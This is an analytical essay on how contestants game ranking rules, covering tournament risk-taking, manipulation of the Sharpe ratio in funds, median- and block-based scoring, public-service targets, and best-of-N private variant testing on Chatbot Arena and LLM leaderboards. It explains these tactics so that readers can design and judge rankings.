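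With two contestants, both play safe. A weak contestant that plays safe beats another weak one half the time, which gives it a 25% chance of winning overall, compared with 20% if it gambles. A strong contestant wins unless both are weak, so the experimenter gets a strong one 75% of the time.

Adding a third contestant makes it more likely that at least one is strong, but a weak contestant that plays safe now wins only about 8% of the time. Weak contestants therefore gamble, and the chance that a strong one wins falls to 66.5%. (Hvide and Kristiansen print 48.5%, but 66.5% follows from the winning chances they calculate for each type. Their conclusion holds either way.) With very many contestants, everyone gambles and a strong one wins only 56% of the time.

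Recruiting better contestants can backfire in the same way. With two contestants, weak ones start to gamble once more than 60% of the pool is strong. At that point, the chance that a strong contestant wins drops from 84% to about 74%. It rises again as the pool improves further, so the experimenter is worse off only over a limited range of pools. In simulations with normally distributed outcomes and three levels of ability, Hvide and Kristiansen also found that more or better contestants could reduce the chance that the most able type wins.

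*Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) applies this reasoning to meritocracy. Tougher competition can filter out mediocre candidates, but it also gives weaker candidates more reason to take risks. Whether to invite another vendor therefore depends on how the existing vendors would respond.

### When contestants also choose how hard to work

So far, each contestant's mean has been fixed or has changed only through betting. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) lets contestants choose both their risk and their effort, where more effort raises their mean. In the only equilibrium, contestants take too much risk and make too little effort.

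The normal formula suggests why. If two equal contestants have the same standard deviation σ, a small increase in one's mean raises its chance of winning by $1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$ per unit. Doubling both standard deviations leaves each with an even chance of winning but halves the amount by which extra effort improves that chance. Contestants can so take more risk, work less and still win half the time. Hvide suggests giving the top prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output, which can sustain an equilibrium with low risk and high effort.

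The prediction of high risk assumes contestants judge their ability correctly. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players*, a 2025 follow-up to Hvide's model, finds that contestants who overestimate their ability can take less risk than rational ones, as a favourite would in the normal model.

In *Gambling in Contests* (2022), which shares its title with Seel and Strack's paper, letting contestants gamble can make them work harder and leave them better off. Without gambling, contestants in a winner-take-all contest must vary their effort at random to stay unpredictable. This is wasteful if each extra hour of work is more of a burden than the last, because steady effort would produce the same average with less of a burden overall. Gambling can let them stay unpredictable without varying their effort.

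The floor on outcomes may explain much of the contrast with Hvide. In the General Lotto game, a small increase in a contestant's mean raises its probability of winning by 1/(nm) per unit of increase, so effort still has a definite reward even though everyone is gambling. If variance is unlimited, that reward can shrink towards zero.

*Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed mean. Identical contestants choose any distribution of outcomes between 0 and 1, and better distributions cost more. For a broad class of cost functions, more unequal prizes raise the average outcome but also make outcomes riskier.

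In Whitmeyer's winner-take-all case, an outcome's chance of winning is proportional to the marginal cost of making that outcome more likely. If this marginal cost is proportional to the outcome, the equilibrium distribution has the same shape as in General Lotto. With ten contestants, most outcomes are again close to zero and a few are very high, even though each contestant could choose a higher mean at a higher cost. The contestants are identical, so the experimenter can't pick the wrong one but can still badly misjudge how good the winner is.

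## Can a contestant game the Sharpe ratio?

If contestants win by taking more risk, an obvious response is to penalise risk in the score. The Sharpe ratio does this by dividing by the standard deviation of returns. Investors use it to compare fund managers, and the M6 forecasting contest ranked its investment entries by a similar ratio.

The penalty works against the gamble from the earlier vendor example. With a safe rate of zero, the true ratio is 0.45 for the weaker vendor's natural campaign and only 0.15 for its gamble. The ratio also has a statistical justification, since multiplying it by the square root of the number of returns gives the t-statistic for testing whether the true average exceeds the safe rate.

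In *The fair reward problem*, Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019) simulated a population in which each agent had a fixed growth rate (skill) and a fixed volatility (luck). When they ranked agents by their results after a short period, the top group contained many of the luckiest. With growth of 5–10% a year and volatility of 20–30%, skill takes between 4 and 36 years to matter as much as luck. When they ranked agents by the Sharpe ratio over one year, higher-ranked groups had more skill and less volatility, even with only two observations per agent. But these agents could not respond to the ranking, and their returns had no hidden crashes.

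The ratio also doesn't measure what many experimenters want. Doubling every return's excess over the safe rate leaves the ratio unchanged, which suits an investor who can borrow to scale up a cautious fund. A firm usually can't scale up a cautious advertising campaign that way. It would rather have a campaign that earns 20 per customer with a standard deviation of 4 than one that earns 9 with a standard deviation of 1, but the second has the higher ratio. And if a contestant's average is below the safe rate, its ratio is negative, and more variance raises it toward zero.

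### Selling insurance against rare crashes

Suppose a fund has a 98% chance each month of gaining 1% and a 2% chance of losing 60%. It could get these returns by selling insurance against a market crash and collecting premiums until the crash comes. Its expected return is 0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60%, or −0.22% a month.

The chance of twelve months without a crash is $0.98^{12}$, or about 78%. In such a year the fund gains 12.7% and its measured variance is zero, which makes its ratio infinite. If small fluctuations give its returns a standard deviation of 0.2%, its monthly ratio is about 5. A skilled manager who averages 1% a month above the safe rate with a standard deviation of 3% has a true ratio of 0.33, and would almost never score 5 in a one-year test. The insurance-selling fund therefore beats the skilled manager about 78% of the time, although its true ratio is slightly negative.

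In the General Lotto game, contestants produced many poor results and a few enormous ones. Contestants ranked by the Sharpe ratio do the reverse, producing many small gains and a rare disaster. The steady gains raise the ratio, and a contestant who suffers a disaster loses only the contest.

A longer test catches more of these funds, but slowly. A fund's chance of a clean record is 30% over five years and 9% over ten. If ten contestants sell insurance against unrelated crashes, the chance that at least one has a clean ten-year record is still about 60%.

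*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes a Dallas hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, that boasted in 1998 of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". According to the *Wall Street Journal*, its manager told investors that the fund could lose money only if certain stocks fell by more than 30%. Goetzmann and colleagues infer that the fund had sold put options, which pay their buyer when prices fall below a set level. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million.

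### Reshaping returns with options

The insurance seller's Sharpe ratio looks good only until the crash. Options can also raise a fund's true ratio, and then it stays higher no matter how much data the experimenter collects.

This is possible because the standard deviation counts unusually large gains as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagine an analyst who knows in advance which companies in each industry will do better than the others. From 1981 to 1999, a portfolio based on this knowledge would have earned at least 46% every year and 64% on average, but its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26. The insurance seller's monthly ratio of 5 is equivalent to a yearly ratio of about 17.

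A manager can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the highest returns, even in exchange for nothing. Goetzmann and colleagues calculate that a fund with a monthly ratio of 0.6 would give up about 5% of its average return if the experimenter measured monthly returns, and more than 60% if the experimenter measured yearly returns.

Selling the highest returns is better than discarding them. Suppose that outcome i of the market has true probability $p_i$, and that $\hat p_i$ is the price of a claim that pays 1 in that outcome, adjusted for interest. Then the highest possible ratio, $S_*$, and the returns above the safe rate that achieve it, $x_i^*$, are

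$$S_*^2=\sum_i\frac{\hat p_i^{\,2}}{p_i}-1,\qquad x_i^*=\bar x+\frac{\bar x}{S_*^2}\left(1-\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average return above the safe rate. The manager should have low returns in outcomes that are expensive relative to their probability. These are mostly crashes, because investors pay extra for protection against them. In good times the ratio $\hat p_i/p_i$ can fall towards zero but no further, so the manager's return has an upper limit. The best strategy thus earns steady, moderate returns and occasionally suffers a very large loss.

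A manager can get most of the possible increase in the Sharpe ratio with only one or two ordinary options. In one example, a stock index has an expected return 10 percentage points above the safe rate, a volatility of 15% and an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.631. A manager who holds the index and sells call options, giving up 84% of any gain above about 1%, raises the ratio to 0.731. Selling a particular mix of calls and puts raises it to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748. If the index fell by 20%, the fund with both kinds of option would lose about 38%.

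A manager can gain less when the experimenter measures returns more often. Across nine combinations of risk and return, Goetzmann and colleagues found that the best strategy raised the Sharpe ratio by 5–42% with yearly returns but by only 0.4–2.8% with monthly ones. Prices move less in a month than in a year, so the manager has less room to reshape the returns. Measuring monthly is therefore a simple defence against this tactic, though it would not expose a manager who sells insurance against a crash that has not yet happened.

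These figures are for trading with no transaction costs. In a later study from the same group, *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, Ingersoll and Welch (2007) found that gaming can substantially affect popular measures even when transaction costs are high.

Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011) are more sceptical in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*. They derive the best option strategy for a manager whom investors judge against a market index. If options are priced by the standard Black-Scholes model, the strategy improves the Sharpe ratio only slightly, and an investor would need thousands of monthly observations to find a statistically significant gain. The gain can be significant if options cost more than the index's actual volatility justifies. In practice, managers who held the S&P 500 index and sold options on it achieved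 significant gains. Because a contest has no significance test, even a slight improvement can decide a close one.

### Changing leverage after a good or bad start

A manager who sees the early results can adjust how much it borrows to enlarge its bets (its leverage). This gives later returns more or less weight in the final average and standard deviation.

A hypothetical manager is 40% of the way through the test, and its investments have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6. So far its returns have averaged 2 percentage points below the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 15%. If later returns match their expected mean and variance, the manager's ratio for the whole test will be 0.29 if it keeps the same volatility and 0.41 if it multiplies its bets by five. The larger bets raise the ratio because they make the early losses a small part of a much more volatile record. The formula of Goetzmann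 and colleagues gives a limit of 0.43 with unlimited leverage.

After a good start, the best adjustment is much smaller. If early returns averaged 14 points above the safe rate, the manager should reduce risk slightly, but this raises the final ratio by less than 0.01. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes a manager who protects an early gain by moving entirely into safe investments. In the 14-point example, that would cut the ratio from 0.72 to 0.48, because the average excess return falls proportionally more than the standard deviation.

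A manager can partly make up for a bad start but keeps the benefit of a good one, so a volatile opening is attractive. Making contestants commit to a plan in advance would limit this tactic, as in Seel and Strack's betting model. Hiding interim results would not help, because fund managers always know their own returns.

Some hedge funds do this. The investment writer Klement describes a study by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research in which the worst performers in the first half of a year significantly increased their risk in the second half. This may have little to do with the Sharpe ratio, since managers usually receive a share of gains without paying for losses. Goetzmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which hedge funds increased their volatility after falling behind other funds, but not after falling behind a fixed benchmark. This suggests that rank mattered to them.

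### Smoothing reported values

The tactics so far change a fund's actual returns. A manager can also raise the ratio by changing when the fund reports them. Some assets rarely trade, so the manager has to estimate their value and can spread a loss over several months.

A manager can raise the Sharpe ratio by reporting, each month, the average of that month's and the previous month's true returns. Over a long record, the average return stays the same. If true returns are independent from month to month, this halves the variance of the reported returns, so the Sharpe ratio rises by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, or 41%. Averaging over three months raises it by 73%. No option strategy in Goetzmann and colleagues' calculations does as well with monthly returns, and the manager pays no trading costs.

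Smoothing makes consecutive reported returns correlated. With two-month averages, the correlation is 0.5, because consecutive averages share a month. But an honest fund can show the same pattern if it holds assets whose prices are out of date. *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* (Getmansky, Lo and Makarov, 2003) models this link between hard-to-trade assets and correlated returns. An experimenter who finds the correlation should distrust the ratio, but can't conclude that the manager lied.

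The circumstances in which funds misreport are better evidence of motive. *Hedge Fund Return Misreporting* (Jylhä, 2011) found that misreporting was most common in young funds, in funds whose investors respond strongly to performance, and in months when money was flowing in. Under mild conditions, misreporting also lowers estimates of a fund's risk and raises estimates of its risk-adjusted return.

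### Why unskilled managers can imitate skilled ones

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows that a manager with no skill can imitate any record of high returns, with a probability that is easy to calculate. In the paper's fictional example, a manager named Oz starts a fund with $100 million. He sells 111 contracts, each of which pays $1 million if some event with a 10% probability happens by the end of the year. The buyers pay the fair price of $100,000 per contract, which brings the fund to $111 million. Oz puts it all in government bonds that yield 4%.

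If the event doesn't happen, the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. If it does, the investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and his expected fees over that time exceed $19 million.

A manager who bets at fair odds can multiply a fund by X, relative to a benchmark, with probability 1/X. Beating the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years means multiplying the fund by $1.03^{10}\approx 1.34$, so an unskilled manager has a 74% chance of faking this record. The chance of faking 10% a year for ten years is 39%. More frequent reports don't prevent this, because the manager can imitate each day's return as easily as each year's.

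The obvious remedy is to make managers pay when they fail. Suppose each manager must deposit an amount D, which it loses if the fund crashes, and receives a fee F if it delivers X. A skilled manager could have invested D itself and earned D(X − 1), so it will take part only if F is larger than that. An unskilled manager wins the fee with probability 1/X and otherwise loses the deposit, so its expected profit is

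$$\frac{F}{X}-D\left(1-\frac1X\right)=\frac{F-D(X-1)}{X}.$$

This is positive whenever the skilled manager is willing to take part. Any penalty large enough to deter unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk therefore deters skilled ones too. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) extends the argument to postponed payments and to bonuses that investors can reclaim.

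Skilled managers may also sell crash insurance. In Makarov and Plantin's model (*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, 2015), managers sometimes give up profitable trades for ones that lose money on average and carry hidden crash risk, because these make them look more skilled for a while. Impatient managers are more likely to do so. Makarov and Plantin propose long-term contracts in which the timing of a manager's pay depends on cumulative performance.

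### A measure designed to resist manipulation

Foster and Young's impossibility result concerns pay, and they note that some performance measures are invulnerable to manipulation. Ingersoll and Welch describe one such measure. In the notation that Rácz uses, it is

$$\hat\Theta=\frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\ln\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{ft}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right).$$

Here $r_t$ is the fund's return in period t, $r_{ft}$ is the safe return, T is the number of periods and $\Delta t$ is the length of each period in years. The number $\rho$ is the investor's aversion to risk, usually set between 2 and 4.

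The sum comes from power utility, a standard model in which wealth $W$ has utility $W^{1-\rho}/(1-\rho)$, so each extra dollar matters less to an investor as wealth grows. The measure averages the utility of the fund's returns, then finds the steady yearly return above the safe rate that would give the same average. With $\rho=3$, a month in which the insurance seller gains 1% adds 0.98 to the sum, while a month in which it loses 60% adds 6.25. Because $1-\rho$ is negative, a larger sum means a lower score. The insurance seller's long-run score is about −49% a year, compared with about +10% for the skilled manager with the true ratio of 0.33.

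Rácz lists four properties such a measure needs. It must increase with returns, so that real profits count, and be concave, so that a manager can't raise it just by adding risk. It must treat each period separately, so that a manager has no reason to change the level of risk after a good or bad start. It must also have the power form, which makes it consistent with a market in equilibrium.

The last property, that an uninformed manager does best by holding the benchmark, requires $\rho$ to equal the benchmark's average return above the safe rate divided by its variance. If the benchmark earns 6 percentage points above the safe rate with a variance of 0.02, the right $\rho$ is 3. If the experimenter uses 2 instead, an uninformed manager can raise its score from about 4.0% to 4.5% by borrowing to hold one and a half times the benchmark.

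The measure is also easier to game with false reports than with trading. Rácz's approximation implies that smoothing can raise the score, although he writes that it cannot. For a given average log return, the score falls by $(\rho-1)/2$ times the variance, so lower reported variance raises it whenever $\rho$ is greater than 1. For the skilled manager above, two-month smoothing would add about half a percentage point a year, a much smaller distortion than the 41% increase in the Sharpe ratio.

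### Does it survive a contest for first place?

The measure prevents uninformed managers from raising their expected score, but contestants want to raise their chance of having the top score. With only one return per contestant, the power and the logarithm cancel, and the measure increases with the return for any $\rho$. It then ranks contestants in the same order as the raw return does, and they will gamble as they do in General Lotto.

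Using twelve monthly returns doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an unskilled manager competes with the skilled one, whose yearly score averages about 10% with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. An unskilled manager who holds only safe assets scores zero and wins about 16% of the time. One who instead makes a fair bet each month, gaining about 2.4% with a probability of 97.7% and otherwise losing everything, gets through the year 76% of the time. The resulting score of 28% beats the skilled manager in about 95% of cases, so the betting manager wins about 72% of the time overall. The betting manager's expected score is minus infinity, because a total loss has infinitely negative utility, but in a winner-take-all contest a very bad score is no worse than a narrow defeat.

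More data helps limit gaming, as it did with the sample mean. Over ten years, the best steady bet of this kind wins only about 21% of the time, although a manager holding safe assets would win less than 0.1% of the time. The Sharpe ratio may still suit an investor who pays each manager according to their score and can enforce losses, but not one who simply hires the top-ranked manager.

An experimenter can also use the measure to look for suspicious records. Rácz describes the doubt ratio of Brown and co-authors, which estimates how risk-averse an investor must be to prefer safe assets to the fund. It is approximately $1+2\bar x/s^2$, where $\bar x$ and $s^2$ are the average and variance of returns above the safe rate. The skilled manager's ratio is about 23, and the insurance seller's is about 5,000 in a year without a crash. Among 1,710 hedge funds, Brown and co-authors found 34 with ratios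 significantly above 150, and other statistical tests flagged 27 of those as suspicious.

A contestant that knows the threshold can stay below it. The insurance seller would bring its doubt ratio under 150 by adding enough ordinary market risk to raise its monthly standard deviation from 0.2% to 1.2%. Its monthly Sharpe ratio would still be above 0.8, more than twice the skilled manager's true ratio. The returns alone cannot reveal a crash that has not happened, so the experimenter would have to inspect the fund's holdings. Foster and Young think such transparency would help, but warn that it is extremely difficult to design measures of risk exposure that managers can't get around with derivatives.

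## Are the median and the best result harder to game than the mean?

The sample median is the middle outcome when a contestant's results are sorted. Ranking by the median stops some gambles. In the earlier purchase-count example, the weaker vendor raised its variance by chasing rare bulk orders of ten items. About 91% of its customers would buy nothing, so its median would be 0, compared with 1 for its natural campaign.

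A few extreme outcomes barely move the median, however large they are. This keeps a contestant from winning through a handful of lucky results, but it also means that the worse half of the contestant's outcomes can get even worse without lowering its score.

### Sacrificing almost half the customers

Suppose a vendor with 100 customers earns 10 from each of 51 and loses 20 on each of the other 49. Its median is 10, which beats the median of an honest vendor that earns 8 from every customer, but its mean is −4.7.

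If the vendor can decide which customers to treat well, it wins every time. If each customer instead has an independent 51% chance of yielding 10, the vendor wins 54% of the time with 100 customers, 73% with 1,000 and 98% with 10,000. A larger experiment helps this vendor because it loses only when the sample is unlucky.

The more a contestant can lose on each unit, the higher it can push its median for a given mean. If it earns M from just over half its units and loses L on each of the rest, its mean μ is about (M − L)/2, so its median M is about 2μ + L. A vendor that averages 5 per customer and can't lose money on any of them could therefore reach a median of almost 10, and beat a rival that earns 9 from every customer. If it could lose up to 20 per customer, it could reach almost 30.

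This assumes that a vendor can shift profit freely from one customer to another. If both vendors can do this and face the same limit on losses, the one with the higher mean can still reach the higher median. The firm then picks the right vendor, but both vendors have treated almost half their customers as badly as they could.

### Why outcomes near the median matter

A contestant that can't sacrifice customers so precisely can still change how noisy its median is. Let m be the true median and f(m) the density of outcomes there, which measures how tightly outcomes are packed around m. In a sample of k outcomes, the share below m varies around one half with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt k)$. Moving a short distance d from m passes over a share f(m)d of the outcomes, so the sample median has to move by about $1/(2\sqrt k f(m))$ to make up for a typical error in that share. Its large-sample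 variance is therefore

$$\frac{1}{4k\,f(m)^2}.$$

If two contestants have medians $m_1$ and $m_2$ and densities $f_1$ and $f_2$ at those medians, contestant 1 wins with probability

$$P_1\approx\Phi\left(\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,(m_1-m_2)}{\sqrt{1/f_1^2+1/f_2^2}}\right).$$

A weaker contestant wants a small $f_1$, with few outcomes near its median, and a stronger one wants a large $f_1$.

For normally distributed outcomes, the variance of the median is $\pi\sigma^2/(2k)$, which is 57% larger than the variance of the mean. A firm that switches from the mean to the median needs 57% more customers to choose as reliably between honest vendors. The switch doesn't remove the incentive to gamble. It multiplies every variance by the same factor, so if a vendor choosing between campaigns with normally distributed outcomes would gamble under the mean, it would also gamble under the median.

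Ranking by the median can also reward a weaker contestant for splitting its results into a high and a low cluster, which ranking by the mean does not. Suppose two vendors with 100 customers each have normally distributed profits with a standard deviation of 4, and their means are 8 and 9. The weaker vendor wins 4% of the time on the mean and 8% on the median. It then treats half its customers generously and half poorly, so that profits cluster around 11.5 and 4.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 within each cluster. Its overall mean, median and variance stay the same. It still wins 4% of the time on the mean, but it now wins more than 20% of the time on the median because few of its outcomes are near 8.

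A stronger vendor does the reverse. If it earns exactly 9 from 30% of its customers, more than 9 from 35% and less than 9 from the other 35%, then in more than 99% of tests with 100 customers its median will be exactly 9, however much it loses on the bottom 35%.

### Winning most of the blocks

An experimenter can also group the units and count how many groups each contestant wins. Statisticians often divide units into blocks of similar units, such as married and unmarried customers, and assign treatments at random within each block. In an appendix, Toulis and colleagues extend their theory to this design by scoring each block separately and choosing the contestant that wins the most blocks.

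They argue that if the score is incentive-compatible within each block, it is also incentive-compatible overall, provided that a contestant's choice in one block doesn't restrict its choices in the others. A contestant then does best by maximising its chance in every block. But vendors often have limited money or skilled staff, and whatever they use on one block is unavailable for the rest.

Suppose there are three blocks, and the vendor that spends more on a block wins it. One vendor has a budget of 30 and spends 10 on each block. A rival with a budget of 21 can win two of the three by spending 10.5 on each of those and nothing on the third. With five blocks, the rival needs just over 60% of the larger budget, and with 101 blocks, just over 50%. So the more blocks the experiment has, the less the rival needs to spend. If the vendor with the larger budget anticipates this tactic, the two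 are playing a Colonel Blotto game.

When luck affects the results, a vendor has less reason to abandon a block, but doing so can still help. A weaker vendor that wins each of three blocks 30% of the time wins a majority 21.6% of the time. It gains by abandoning one block if this raises its chance in each of the other two to at least 47%. A stronger vendor that wins each block 70% of the time would need to raise its chance in each of the other two to 89%. Either vendor might abandon a block that takes a lot of resources to win.

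The rule can also choose the wrong vendor when everyone is honest. If one vendor earns 20 per customer in one block and 5 in each of two others, and its rival earns 6 in all three, the rival wins by two blocks to one. But if the blocks are of equal size, the first vendor averages 10 per customer and the rival only 6. Adding up profits across blocks would avoid this error, and vendors would no longer have a reason to abandon blocks they don't need for a majority. However, they could then gamble on the total.

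### Targets that count passes

A contestant's median exceeds a given level if more than half of its units do, so ranking by the median is like counting the units that pass a threshold. Public services are often judged by thresholds, and their managers have found several ways to meet them.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the English health service in the early 2000s, when the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services that depended heavily on targets. Ambulance services, for example, had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. A nine-minute response counted the same as a forty-minute one, and cutting a nine-minute response to eight helped a service meet the target more than cutting a forty-minute response to twenty. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times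 to less than eight minutes.

Hospitals had targets for maximum waiting times, and auditors found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Emergency departments were supposed to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, but the clock started only when patients came inside, so some had to wait in ambulances outside until the department was confident of meeting the target.

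The reported share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of this improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the data systematically. The evidence shows that some managers gamed thresholds, but it doesn't show that thresholds did more harm than good.

### Ranking by the best result

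Some contests rank contestants by their single best result, as the long jump does. If a contestant gets N independent draws from the same normal distribution, all of them fall below x standard deviations above the mean with probability $\Phi(x)^N$. The density of the best draw is the derivative of this, so the expected best draw, in standard deviations above the mean, is

$$c_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx,$$

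where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

| Draws (N) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

A short argument shows why the growth is slow. For any positive t, $e^{t\max X_i}$ is at most the sum of the $e^{tX_i}$, and that sum has expectation $Ne^{t^2/2}$. Since the exponential function is convex, $e^{tc_N}$ is also at most $Ne^{t^2/2}$, so $c_N\le(\ln N)/t+t/2$. Choosing $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}$ gives $c_N\le\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The first few draws help most, and going from 10 draws to 100 adds less than one standard deviation.

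If each draw is one customer's result, ranking vendors by their best result strongly rewards variance. In the original vendor example, with 25 customers each, the weaker vendor's natural campaign (mean 2, variance 20) has an expected best result of 10.8, compared with 11.0 for its rival's (mean 9, variance 1). If the weaker vendor instead takes the gamble with mean 1.5 and variance 100, its expected best result rises to 21.2. Extra variance therefore makes the weaker vendor the favourite, which it could never do under the sample mean. Adding customers increases the reward for variance because each vendor gets more draws.

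The draws can also be separate versions of a contestant's entry, each tested on k units. If the versions are equally good, submitting the highest-scoring of N raises the expected score by $c_N\sigma/\sqrt k$ without raising quality. This gain shrinks as k grows, but the chance of beating an equally good rival with a single version does not. That chance is N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 versions is equally likely to score highest, so a contestant with ten versions wins 91% of the time. A larger k only reduces the quality gap that extra versions can overcome.

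Similar versions help less because they share part of their luck. If the scores of any two versions have correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.56, the expected gain from ten versions is about 1.02 standard deviations instead of 1.54.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. It ranks them with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a competitor with strength $\pi_i$ beats one with strength $\pi_j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. On Arena's scale, an AI model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

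Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how companies used private tests on this site. They combined records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who made it. They counted 10 private variants from Google, none from academic labs, and 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Some attributions may be wrong, since models can misidentify themselves.

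A provider could test many variants, see their scores and publish only the one it preferred. Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage this gives, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

They also ran two tests on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.

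In its reply, Arena disputed much of this and said the researchers had chosen the variance in their simulation arbitrarily. Its own analysis found that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points, which would fade as new users voted. It also argued that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error, and that any provider could test private variants if the site had capacity.

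The operators are right about the identical copies. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But best-of-N selection relies on the same chance variation, so a provider that publishes the higher-scoring copy passes four competitors without improving its model.

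In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note on the simulation, the operators distinguish this luck from real differences between variants. They think helping a provider find its best variant is part of what a benchmark is for. The share of the gain that is real depends on how much the variants differ. If their true scores have standard deviation τ and the sampling noise has standard deviation σ, a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winner's expected advantage is real. The operators' figure of 11 points implies a σ of about 5. If τ is also 5, half the advantage is luck, but if τ is 15, only a tenth is. Private testing may therefore inflate scores less than the 100-point figure suggests, while still giving providers with many variants a large advantage over those with one.

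A real advantage on Arena may also reflect voters' tastes more than general quality. In April 2025, Arena criticised Meta for not making clear that the Llama 4 model it had entered was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 Arena prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that an AI judge had scored those 500 prompts, so the result does not show how human voters would have judged the model.

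### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant tested and limit how many each provider can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a provider releases. Willison, a software developer, objected that the provider can choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

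Arena did make its rules clearer. A mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed every provider to test several variants. Arena also promised a public list of retired models from June 2025, and the release of all votes behind the public leaderboard from July. It now publishes each model's rank with a range of plausible ranks, so readers can see when a lead is within the margin of error.

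Arena's main safeguard against selection is a warning label. In 2025, Arena planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied a "preliminary" label to any model tested anonymously before release, until it had "enough" new votes. To get a score through early access on the site, providers also had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one they would release.

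These rules remained in place in October 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Providers could still test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several changes to scoring methods between April and October 2026, but no limit on private testing.

New votes remove the luck only gradually if the old votes still count. A model with a lucky 11-point advantage after 3,000 votes would keep about 6.6 points of it after another 2,000 votes.

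### How much selection can a narrow lead survive?

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a provider tested. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many variants a provider could have tested before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. That number depends on how strongly the variants' scores correlate. In their illustrative scenarios, choosing among 27 correlated variants requires the same lead as choosing among 5 to 19 independent ones.

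They applied the method to 394 comparisons between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six tests. In 391 of them, the lead was not significant even assuming no hidden variants. The top-ranked model's lead could survive selection among 27 variants only if the correlation between the variants' scores was at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for selection effects in the estimates.

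This correlation is hard to guess. In one family of closely related models, it was 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 for the average score that determined the ranking. The average gave a small mathematics test as much weight as a much larger general knowledge test. Most of its noise therefore came from the mathematics test, on which the models were less alike. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the knowledge test instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

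Picking the best of the public entries can also produce a misleading lead. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly resampled the tasks in 14 benchmarks, ranked the models again and measured how far each new winner's score exceeded its original one. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that luck had inflated the top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, was 0.9 points. Its record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

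### When the experimenter wants the median or the best result

Toulis and colleagues note that the experimenter could care about the median outcome instead of the average outcome assumed so far. The campaign that earns 10 from 51% of customers and loses 20 on the rest would then be better than one that earns 8 from everybody, and a vendor that chose the first would not be gaming. Similarly, a political party that needs a majority of seats wants a campaign manager who will abandon hopeless districts.

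Ranking by the sample median can still reward the wrong action. In the earlier example, the weaker vendor split its customers into two clusters and kept its median at 8. If the split had lowered its median to 7.5, the vendor would still have won about 10% of the time, compared with 8% for its natural campaign. It would therefore prefer to split its customers, even though the firm would want the campaign with the higher median.

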